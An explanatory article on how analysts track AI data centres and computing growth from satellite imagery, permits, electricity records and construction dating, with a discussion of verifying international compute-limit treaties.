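# Tracking the growth of AI from power use, data centre construction and network traffic

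## What can be measured from outside an AI data centre

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of nearby buildings, filled with computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public list of these sites, counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or an operator and are less than about 10 km apart. The largest on its list, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has computers that can draw 1,246 megawatts (MW), more than the city of Seattle uses on average. Owners publish only part of what they install, but a site of that size needs land, cooling, electricity and fibre-optic cable, and these leave traces in satellite pictures, permit files, utility records and the air downwind. Analysts use these traces to estimate how much AI computing exists and how fast it is growing.

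### What is on the site

The computing happens on AI chips, which are processors built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. The chips sit in servers, which are stacked in racks. Nvidia's standard rack, the NVL72, holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. It draws more than 100 kilowatts (kW), according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, while a rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10 kW.

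Nearly all of that electricity ends as heat. Liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers outdoors. Chillers work like refrigerators, while cooling towers let some of the water evaporate. From above, this equipment looks like boxes with fans on top, lined up beside the hall or on its roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists it as one mark of a modern AI data centre, along with rows of backup generators, usually diesel, and a substation, which brings grid electricity down to a usable voltage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives a rule of thumb that a big building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Some sites also have gas turbines for behind-the-meter generation, meaning power that the site produces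 for its own use without it passing through the utility's meter.

Much of this equipment also leaves a paper record. Diesel generators pollute the air, so in the United States their owner normally needs an air quality permit. The permit documents give the number of generators and the capacity of each, and applications often include the address, the blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Utilities sometimes provide details too, as in July 2024, when the Memphis utility marked two substations for the first Colossus site on a satellite picture and labelled them with their capacities, 8 MW and 150 MW. Fibre-optic cables mostly run underground, so the evidence about them comes from network records and traffic measurements.

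Neither the chips in a data centre nor the identity of their users can be seen from outside. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images therefore have limited value for tracking computing power, since the number of chips, their type and their power use are all hard to extract. The Federation of American Scientists report agrees about the chips but supports using imagery to follow construction and make rough estimates of capacity. Even rough estimates are difficult for some buildings. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips.

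### The quantities

Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts, so energy is power multiplied by time. A facility that draws 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

IT power is the power of the computing equipment alone. Facility power also includes cooling, losses in power conversion, lighting and other overheads. The 99 sites on Epoch AI's list at the end of November 2026 had 15.7 GW of IT power capacity and 20.4 GW of facility power capacity, a ratio of 1.3. Two ratios have similar names, and confusing them causes errors. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the *energy* a facility uses over some period divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Peak PUE is the same ratio for power *capacity*. It tends to be a little higher because the cooling plant must be able to handle the hottest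 day of the summer. Google's data centres averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025.

Capacity is the most that a site can draw or compute, and actual use is lower. The load factor is average power draw divided by power capacity, though electricity analysts often divide by the highest demand reached instead, which gives a higher number. Epoch AI estimates that average draw is 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a 1 GW facility would use about 5.3 to 7.0 TWh a year, compared with 8.76 TWh at full capacity.

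The basic unit of computing is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Because chips differ so much, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip, or 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Colossus 2, at an estimated 1.475 million H100-equivalents, has a theoretical peak of about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

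Those operations are used for training, which produces or improves a model, or for inference, which runs a finished model to produce answers. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Colossus 2 could do that in two days at its theoretical peak, but a real training run would take longer because none reaches that peak.

### From a building to AI progress

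To estimate how fast AI is advancing from an image of a data centre's roof, an outsider has to make an assumption at each step from the building to its power capacity, then to the electricity used, the chips, the computing capacity, the work done and finally AI progress.

Measuring an AI data centre from outside starts with the assumption that the building is one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) consider satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. They expect difficulty even in distinguishing data centres from other industrial buildings unless the cooling is visible. Public labels are also incomplete, so the screening method in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) does not count an unlabelled data centre as a non-AI one.

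Analysts estimate a data centre's power capacity from its visible equipment, assuming that the owner sized that equipment to the computers inside. Epoch AI, for example, uses the number and size of fans to estimate cooling capacity, and then IT power. Generators are a less reliable guide than they used to be, because the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup capacity than their peak load.

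A data centre's electricity use is its capacity multiplied by its load factor, but for most sites the load factor is a guess. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare check. It uses a NASA satellite instrument to track exhaust from the gas turbines that supply Colossus 2, and finds that emissions lagged behind the installed turbine capacity, which indicates that the operator was running only some of the turbines.

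Analysts usually estimate the number of chips directly from power capacity rather than electricity use. They must assume how much power each chip accounts for, and the chip's own rating is too low. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that the server around it brings the rating to about 1.28 kW per chip, of which real jobs draw about 1 kW, and that cooling raises the load at the meter to roughly 1.6 kW. Dividing a metered load by 700 watts would therefore give more than twice the actual number of chips.

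A data centre's computing capacity depends on the type of chip as much as the number, so a site with more power can have less computing capacity. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, built for the AI company Anthropic, has 1,037 MW of IT power and an estimated 818,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW but about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents.

Estimates of anything beyond computing capacity are much less certain. Capacity is a peak rate from a data sheet, and converting it into work done requires assumptions about how busy the chips are, what they are running and for whom. AI companies rent much of their capacity from firms such as Oracle and Amazon under terms that are often secret. Training also involves more than one big run. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that companies use many times as much computation on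 experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final training runs.

The last assumption, that a given amount of computation yields a given amount of progress, is known to be false over any long period. Better software and hardware keep lowering the energy needed to train and run a model of fixed ability. Ostrovsky writes that growth in model size has so far outweighed these savings, so power demand still climbs. Electricity use could therefore rise steadily while AI capabilities rise much faster.

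Errors along the chain multiply. If the estimates for three links are each 30% too high, the final estimate will be 2.2 times the true value. Researchers can check the early links directly against permits, utility filings or company statements, but there are seldom public records for checking estimates of work done or progress.

### Who does this, and why

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (roughly 2.3-fold growth a year), and the record for computing capacity every seven months since August 2024 (roughly 3.3-fold). Computing capacity has grown faster mostly because newer chips do more computation per watt.

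Grid planners use connection requests to decide how much generation and transmission to build. These are applications to a utility or grid operator to connect a large new electricity user. Many never lead to a connection, so planners risk paying for idle capacity if they expect too many to go ahead, and running short if they expect too few.

SynMax, a company that analyses satellite images, found that several large American projects due in 2026 would miss their dates by more than three months, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies involved denied it. Professional trackers also disagree widely. Sightline Climate estimated that about 5 GW of the 12 GW expected in the United States in 2026 was under construction. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own model of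 the industry, replied that just two companies had more than 5 GW under way.

Environmental researchers study data centres as sources of pollution. Gauld and colleagues estimate that the Colossus 2 turbines emitted about 870 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour after February 2026, about 19 times the rate expected from the permit for the site's permanent turbines. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) covers 403 large American sites and uses satellite imagery to check the facility data.

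People designing checks on international AI agreements need the most complete data. Forecasters can use an incomplete list of sites by estimating what share of all AI computing capacity it includes and scaling up, but this doesn't help an inspector find a hidden cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. Parshall argues that electricity records could reveal clusters as small as 16 chips if they have their own meter. Unlike satellite detection, this would require the utilities' cooperation.

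Several public projects serve these groups. Epoch AI's list gives the power, computing capacity and construction dates for each site, and covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's Open Source Data Center Atlas maps data centres of all kinds from public sources. Data Center Map and Baxtel are directories of locations that vary in completeness. The Better Data Center Project tracks data centres' power plants, and its *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of gas capacity planned for data centres' own supply. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California has estimated data centre electricity use since the field began.

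### Where the practice came from

Early estimates of data centre energy use were too high. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that the internet had used 8% of American electricity in 1998 and would use half by 2008. RMI, an energy research organisation whose co-founder Amory Lovins disputed the figures, notes that they had prepared the underlying paper for a group with coal industry funding. Researchers at Berkeley Lab examined electricity bills. The lab's *Data center energy use* (2002) reports that computer rooms in five data centres used a quarter to a third of the power density their designers had allowed for, and that all the hosting-type data centres in the country together used less than 500 MW. The exaggerated totals came partly from treating rated power as actual power, a mistake that people can still make when they estimate power use from permits.

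*Worldwide electricity used in data centers* (Koomey, 2008) gave the first detailed world total. Its estimate is bottom-up, meaning that it adds up devices or sites, whereas a top-down estimate starts from an aggregate such as electricity sales. Koomey calculated that 27.3 million servers, drawing an average of 257 watts each, used about 61 TWh in 2005. Storage and networking equipment raised the total to 76 TWh, and an assumed PUE of 2.0 doubled it to 152.5 TWh, about 1% of world electricity use and twice the total for 2000.

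The *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (2008) projected that electricity use by American data centres would nearly double again in five years if trends held, but they didn't. In *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years*, Koomey attributed part of the slowdown to computing moving into very large data centres, which kept their servers busier and so needed fewer of them. For years the amount of computing grew much faster than the electricity used, so estimates of computing growth based on power use alone can be too low.

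Monitoring sites from above predates AI data centres. The arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on "national technical means" such as satellites, overflights and seismographs because the Soviet Union objected to inspectors on its soil (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025). The International Atomic Energy Agency later used satellite imagery from member states in the case of Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) applies the treaty wording on national technical means to AI. The Federation of American Scientists published a guide to reading satellite pictures of a Chinese nuclear reactor before applying the same skills to data centres.

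The finding that AI models improve as developers use more computation on them joined the two traditions. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes GPT-4 as one point in a long trend towards larger models and more computing, and Epoch AI estimates that the computation behind leading models grows around fivefold a year. Once computation had become a way to forecast AI, there was reason to count the buildings that supply it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) began the public count that November with 13 American sites.

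## Finding the data centres

No public list includes every data centre, let alone every AI data centre, so an outsider has to assemble one. Usually, a news story or company statement gives a town or county, a permit gives an address, and a satellite image then shows whether the building exists and has the right equipment around it. Starting from satellite images is much slower, because any country has many large, plain buildings to check.

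### Announcements and local news

Planned power plants in the United States are easier to track than planned data centres. Cleanview, a company that tracks both, follows more than 10,000 planned power projects, but its *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that data centres have no public queue to download. Developers also tend to work through holding companies for as long as possible. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC, so a search of local records for "Meta" could have found nothing.

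Epoch AI takes its leads from company announcements, news outlets, social media, other organisations' databases and its own earlier list of GPU clusters. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene was on that list, while the researchers learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from a *New York Times* story. Builders and grid operators also provide leads. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, reported on new large electricity users in 2024, many of which were data centres. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites that they had not known about.

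An announcement shows only that a company plans to build a data centre. Fermi America's website describes its Project Matador as under construction, but Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that satellite images showed no noticeable activity there for months because the company had not signed a tenant. Epoch AI therefore lists a planned site only if construction has started and its researchers see a significant chance that the owner will finish it.

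### Existing databases and permits

451 Research sells access to a database of more than 13,000 data centres, which Bobray Bordelon of Princeton University's library calls the most comprehensive available. It includes cryptocurrency sites and ordinary rented server space, so somebody looking for AI chips would have to sort through it. The US government's efficiency labelling programme, ENERGY STAR, names 314 certified data centres but, for security reasons, gives only the state where each one is located.

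A model can help identify which data centres are used for AI. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* trains decision trees on facilities with public evidence of AI hardware, AI work or purpose-built AI infrastructure, to find recorded physical characteristics that distinguish them from other facilities. This produces threshold rules that can be applied to the rest of the list. A facility that meets the rules is more likely to be an AI data centre, but the study uses them as a screen, not as proof. It also counts mixed-use buildings, so a list made this way is broader than a list of dedicated AI sites.

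Permits provide firmer evidence, although the searcher has to know where to look. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources*, which documents a public tracker of data centres and their approvals, shows how much the records vary by place:

- In California, regional air districts keep registers of backup generators, the state energy commission publishes its case files, and a state database holds environmental reviews.
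- In Virginia, the state environmental agency has air permits and generator inventories, and the counties keep records of land-use decisions.
- In Ireland, the sources are local planning registers, national planning cases, industrial emissions licences and publications on grid connections.

County land records give the legal owner of each plot, and the US Environmental Protection Agency's facility registry helps to match different names for the same site. UnGovr uses Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's atlas of data centres only to find candidate sites, then traces every fact it publishes to another source. This is a sensible precaution with any directory, because two directories that agree may have copied the same error.

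Epoch AI's researchers often use AI tools to find and search the right local portal, though they still do some of the work by hand. Less obvious documents can also help. One source for the Goodnight data centre, built by the developer Crusoe, was a tax abatement agreement.

### Satellite images

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent pictures with 10-metre pixels, enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Google Earth is also free and much sharper, but its users cannot choose the date. Commercial suppliers such as Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor sell recent images for roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At $15, one set of images of a 1,000 km² county would cost $15,000, so it makes sense to search with the free pictures and pay only for a close view of a likely site. The Federation's report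 recommends a resolution of 50 cm or better for identifying equipment, and Epoch AI wants 30 cm or better for counting fans.

Epoch AI's researchers combined these steps to find Amazon's site in Madison County, Mississippi. After reading that Amazon had data centres in the county, they searched a large part of it in Google Earth and noticed a big area of freshly cleared land. Zooming in, they saw buildings that could be data centres. They compared a sharper aerial image with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana, and the buildings matched. The comparison was especially useful because Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside. An October 2025 image of the Madison site also shows backup generators in regular rows.

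When analysts have no known building for comparison, they look for external cooling, rows of backup generators and a substation together. Cooling towers have a few very large fans, while air-cooled chillers have a grid of small ones. Backup generators are thin rectangles in evenly spaced rows near the hall, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. Unlike chillers, they have no fans on top. An American substation is usually an open grey slab with metal frames, transformers and cables. In China and the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be inside its own building, and the cables coming out can be the only clue.

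Each of these features is common on its own. Hospitals and hotels have chillers, and a substation beside a data centre may belong to a neighbour. A warehouse can match a data hall in size and roof shape, but it is unlikely to have all three. Together the features indicate a building that uses a great deal of electricity, turns it into heat and must keep running through a power cut, but they do not show that the computers inside run AI.

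The Federation's report casts doubt on finding data centres from images alone, since even very large ones can look too generic to identify. Its study of the Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates includes an image from May 2024 that shows two fenced construction yards on the site. The developer, Khazna, announced the project that October. Until then, an analyst could have seen that somebody was preparing to build but had little reason to suspect a data centre. Epoch AI succeeded in Mississippi, but its researchers already knew the company and the county, so they were not relying on images alone.

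### How complete the lists are

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its list covered 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Scaling the list up to a world total therefore means multiplying its capacity by 2.2 at the central estimate, 3.3 at the low end of the interval, or 1.3 at the high end.

In a July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten give a much lower figure, reporting that the facilities Epoch AI had identified held 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. The two percentages differ in date, units and denominator.

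Most of the gap is probably because the figures come from different dates. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's own estimate from November 2025, which was also 15%. The public list launched that month with 13 sites and had 99 a year later. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the 2025 version, so their figure seems to describe the early list.

A list's share of chips can differ from its share of computing capacity because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, so its sites should have newer chips than average and a higher share of computing than of chips. But for 15% of chips to provide 46% of computing, the listed chips would have to be about three times as powerful as the world average. Units are also unlikely to be the main explanation for the gap between 15% and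 46% because the 15% that Epoch AI reported in 2025 was already a share of computing capacity.

The 2025 estimate used as its denominator all the computing capacity that chip makers had delivered, whereas the December 2026 estimate uses only capacity in operation, which excludes chips waiting to be installed. If the world's stock doubled every year and chips took three months to install, delivered capacity would be about 19% larger than operating capacity, and the change of denominator would turn 15% coverage into 18%.

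Comparing an old copy of the list with a new one overstates growth, because the list's coverage rose from 15% to 46% in 13 months. If coverage triples, the total on the list triples even if nobody builds anything. A growth rate therefore has to come from the opening dates of the sites or from totals corrected for coverage.

The sites still missing tend to be small or in rented space. Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centres are below 100 MW and that together they could account for a significant amount of computing. Small sites attract less news coverage, and some occupy part of an existing commercial building, where they may have no distinctive equipment outside. Rented sites are hard to identify because the permit may name only the landlord, so a building can appear in a general directory with nothing to connect it to AI or to the company using it.

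Coverage is also much better in the United States than elsewhere. Epoch AI lists 15 sites in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. Its researchers accept smaller sites abroad to balance the list, but many governments do not put permits online. China probably accounts for much of the gap. The intelligence company Strider identified 207 AI data centres with Chinese owners, 106 of them operational, which is more than twice the number of sites on Epoch AI's whole list. The two counts are not directly comparable because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites. Even within the United States, access to records depends on the local government.

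The largest American sites are the easiest to find, so the list should be a fairly good guide to the biggest data centre in operation. It is a weaker guide to national shares of AI computing, because it misses a larger share of capacity abroad than in the United States.

### Detection by size

Analysts with no leads would have to search images systematically, and software could help. Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) is the main public test of this idea. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

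This is limited evidence for a boundary at 10 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites Clymer tested. If there were 20, for example, a perfect score would still fit a true miss rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that their threshold rests on a single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller facilities.

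They also don't report how often the classifier mistook an ordinary building for a data centre, which would determine whether the classifier is practical for a national search. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of a million buildings, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to check. By comparison, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, though they thought this was probably too low. The Federation of American Scientists' report still describes automated detection as mostly conceptual, partly because data centres are so difficult to distinguish from other industrial buildings.

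There are physical reasons to expect detection to get harder somewhere below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the cooling needed for three sizes of AI data centre, assuming about 1 kW for each H100-equivalent:

| Capacity | H100-equivalents | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Mostly very large buildings |
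| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | Small outdoor air-conditioning units | Ordinary commercial buildings |

The clue to a 10 MW data centre is cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. The computers fit into about 2,000 m², but big cooling towers normally serve much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. A 1 MW data centre doesn't stand out in this way, because many mid-size buildings have the same chillers. At 0.1 MW there is almost nothing to look for, since 43% of American commercial buildings have similar packaged air-conditioning units. Aircraft and drones give a closer view than satellites, but still only of the outside.

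As chips become more efficient, a smaller site can hold the same computing capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 1 MW site could match the capacity of a current 10 MW site after about five years, and the smaller site's cooling would no longer stand out.

Some facilities resemble AI data centres at any scale, so size cannot be used to tell them apart. Cryptocurrency mines are the most difficult case, because they are also full of chips that run day and night. By 2024 the US Energy Information Administration had identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. They averaged 75 MW each, well above the size at which Clymer's classifier worked, and the largest reached 500 MW. Ordinary cloud data centres can also be mistaken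 for AI data centres, because they have similar halls, generators and substations.

Thermal images can show that a site is running. The satellite company SatVu (2025) released one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, which shows heat from the mine's cooling systems and substations. Such an image may not distinguish a mine from an AI data centre of the same size, because both turn their electricity into heat.

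In electricity records, data centres can be confused with a different set of sites. A data centre's demand is high and changes little between day and night, but so is the demand of smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories. At around 1 MW, the site could also be a cold store, supermarket or telephone exchange. Few of these look like a data centre from above, so using imagery and electricity records together works better than using either alone. If a search of imagery missed 20% of data centres and a search of electricity records missed 30%, and the errors were independent, both would miss only 6%.

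All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone were, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out undetected facilities of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Verifying international agreements

Several researchers have proposed treaties to limit the computing used for AI, and such a treaty needs a way to find the computers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) treats an unauthorised data centre, such as one above an agreed capacity, as a violation in itself. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance and five include power monitoring.

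How useful either method is depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Three of the proposals limit computing capacity: Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Aaron Scher and colleagues. The table converts their limits into H100-equivalents at the 8-bit rate, and then into power at 1 kW each. A limit defined at 16-bit precision would allow about twice as many chips and twice the power.

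| Proposal | Above the limit | Limit | H100-equivalents | Approximate IT power |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aguirre | Prohibited | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 50,500 | 50 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | Prohibited | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 5,050 | 5 MW |
| Aguirre | Licence needed | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 505 | 0.5 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licence needed | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 51 | 0.05 MW |
| Scher and colleagues | Monitored | 16 H100s | 16 | 0.016 MW |

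Imagery could help enforce Aguirre's 50 MW prohibition, at least by identifying sites to inspect. The 5 MW limit falls in the range where Clymer had no test sites, and the three lower limits are far below anything imagery can distinguish. Electricity records might extend the search down to a few megawatts, but the number of candidates grows quickly as the threshold falls. Pilz and Heim estimate 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and a load of that size could belong to any of millions of American commercial customers. Searching the records would also require the utilities' cooperation.

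Other limits apply to the total computation used to train a model, so how quickly a site could reach them depends on its size. If chips achieve 40% of their theoretical peak, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about four years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the level that Aguirre would prohibit, as would Miotti and colleagues. Finishing in six months would take about 80,000 H100-equivalents, or around 80 MW, which should be visible. But Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a 1 MW site could reach in about 15 days.

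Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that verification should concentrate on tracking AI chips instead of searching for data centres. One reason is that a site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to stand out reliably. Developers can also train a single model across several sites, as Google did with Gemini, so the size of one building may not indicate how much computing power its owner can use for a project.

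Another problem is that the training runs that matter keep getting smaller. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. Combined with the 1.6-fold annual improvement in computing per watt, that would reduce the power needed nearly fivefold a year. A model that needed a 100 MW site could then be trained in the same time at a 10 MW site about a year and a half later. These rates come from before 2025 and may not hold, but any steady improvement makes more of the relevant sites too small to find in imagery.

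Scher and Thiergart's remaining arguments are practical. A treaty about AI would ultimately regulate the chips, and most data centres have no chips that it would cover. Some of those data centres run classified government networks, so a rule requiring inspection of every large data centre would meet resistance for little benefit. The supply of chips is easier to monitor because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centre construction, and they think doing so may be enough for domestic regulation.

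Inspections are needed because neither images nor electricity records can show what is inside a building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would use unusually high power consumption as a reason to send inspectors. It adds that governments could share electricity data more readily than most intelligence, since it is less sensitive. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images and public information as supplements, most useful for deciding which suspect sites to inspect. Their proposal has six main layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The devices and sensors still need substantial development,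 but whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation.

Chip records would also shorten the search. If a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would only have to find the chips that already existed when it took effect. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips with no known owner.

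## Dating construction and start-up

To calculate a growth rate from a list of sites, analysts need to know when each one started running, but owners seldom publish start dates for individual buildings. Analysts can estimate these dates from a series of overhead images, because builders put up data centres in much the same order everywhere and most of the steps are visible from above.

If an analyst dated every opening three months too early, the estimated growth rate would still be correct, but the total on any given day would be about 23% too high for a quantity that doubles every ten months. The growth rate is wrong when the dating error changes over time. For example, if builders became faster and the analyst kept assuming the old build time, the estimated growth rate would be too low.

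### From cleared land to a finished building

The Federation of American Scientists report lists eight stages of construction, which fit into six rows here. Commissioning means testing the power and cooling before normal work begins.

| Stage | What an image shows | Resolution needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Bare earth, site outline, new roads | 10 m |
| Foundations | Slabs and the layout of the halls | About 1 m or better |
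| Steel frame | Thin metal framework above the slab | About 1 m or better |
| Roof and walls | A large pale surface replacing the frame | 10 m for the roof |
| Cooling and substation | Chillers, cooling towers, generators, transformers | 50 cm, or 30 cm to count fans |
| Commissioning | Some fans turning, building work still around the hall | 30 cm, or a drone |

Free Sentinel-2 pictures, with a resolution of 10 metres, arrive roughly every three days, according to Epoch AI, although cloud can hide the ground. Sharper pictures come irregularly, and a recent one costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $500 each, monthly pictures of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list would cost almost $600,000 a year. A sharp picture of the foundations can be worth buying, because the slab sometimes shows where the rows of racks will stand, and the roof soon covers the slab.

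The spacing of the images limits the precision of any date. An event happened between the last image without it and the first image with it, so a guess at the midpoint is wrong by at most half the gap. At Stargate in Abilene, Building 2 looked unfinished on 26 September 2025 and finished on 15 January 2026, a gap of 111 days. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* narrows the range with a state building filing that gave 24 December as the expected completion date.

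### Typical build times

Among the sites Epoch AI tracked in November 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The first buildings on a site open sooner. The dates below come from the Abilene page and three others, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Meta Eagle Mountain* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

| First buildings to open | Clearing began | Running | Months | IT power |
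|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Abilene, Texas (Building 1) | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | 103 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Buildings 1–7) | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 | 398 MW |
| Eagle Mountain, Utah (Buildings 1–2) | October 2023 | December 2025 | 26 | 133 MW |
| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin (Building 1) | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 | 369 MW |

Size is a poor guide to speed here, since Amazon opened almost four times as much power at New Carlisle as Crusoe did at Abilene in about the same time. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which covers 138 American projects due in 2025, also reports that large campuses often finished as fast as smaller ones. The median build was five months shorter than in older data. The fastest project was Meta's, which put GPU clusters in fabric tents before the permanent walls were ready. SynMax excludes the tents and the most extreme delays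 from its median, so the figure describes an ordinary build and is little help in judging the risk of a very late one.

Published build times also start from different points. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months for a typical build. The Federation's report gives 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) say a build can take more than four years from the land purchase. An analyst who adds 12 months to the date of a land purchase could estimate a completion date three years too early.

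When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete. This allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, the researchers don't count the building as running until that equipment appears.

By the 150-day rule, the first seven buildings at New Carlisle would have been operating by June 2025. In October, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running there, which is consistent with seven operating buildings. Later buildings seem to have taken longer. Epoch AI allowed more than seven months after roofing for Buildings 8 to 11 and about nine for Buildings 17 and 18, because outdoor equipment was unfinished. It allowed eight months for a building elsewhere that was waiting for cooling towers. These dates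 are also estimates, but they suggest that 150 days is closer to a minimum than an average.

### The Ajman data centre

Khazna's project in Ajman is a useful test of company statements because free images cover most of its construction. The company planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. The Federation's report compares its announcements with pictures taken around the same time:

| Khazna's claim | What the images show |
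|---|---|
| 15 October 2024: construction has begun | 14 October: the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed ground, recognisable in November as a road under construction |
| October 2024: operational by the third quarter of 2025 | 22 August 2025: part of the main building still at foundation level |
| 21 April 2025: the steel structures are complete | 3 April: foundations unfinished, with bare ground to the east; 28 May and 10 June: pale material, probably concrete, over the dark foundation layer |
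| April 2025: first phase due for completion in December 2026 | 13 November 2025: roof well advanced |

The first claim was accurate, but the steel claim was almost certainly inaccurate. The April image alone does not settle this, because Khazna had another 18 days to work before the announcement. The summer images are stronger evidence, since the metal framework was only nearing completion in late August. The Federation's report says Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

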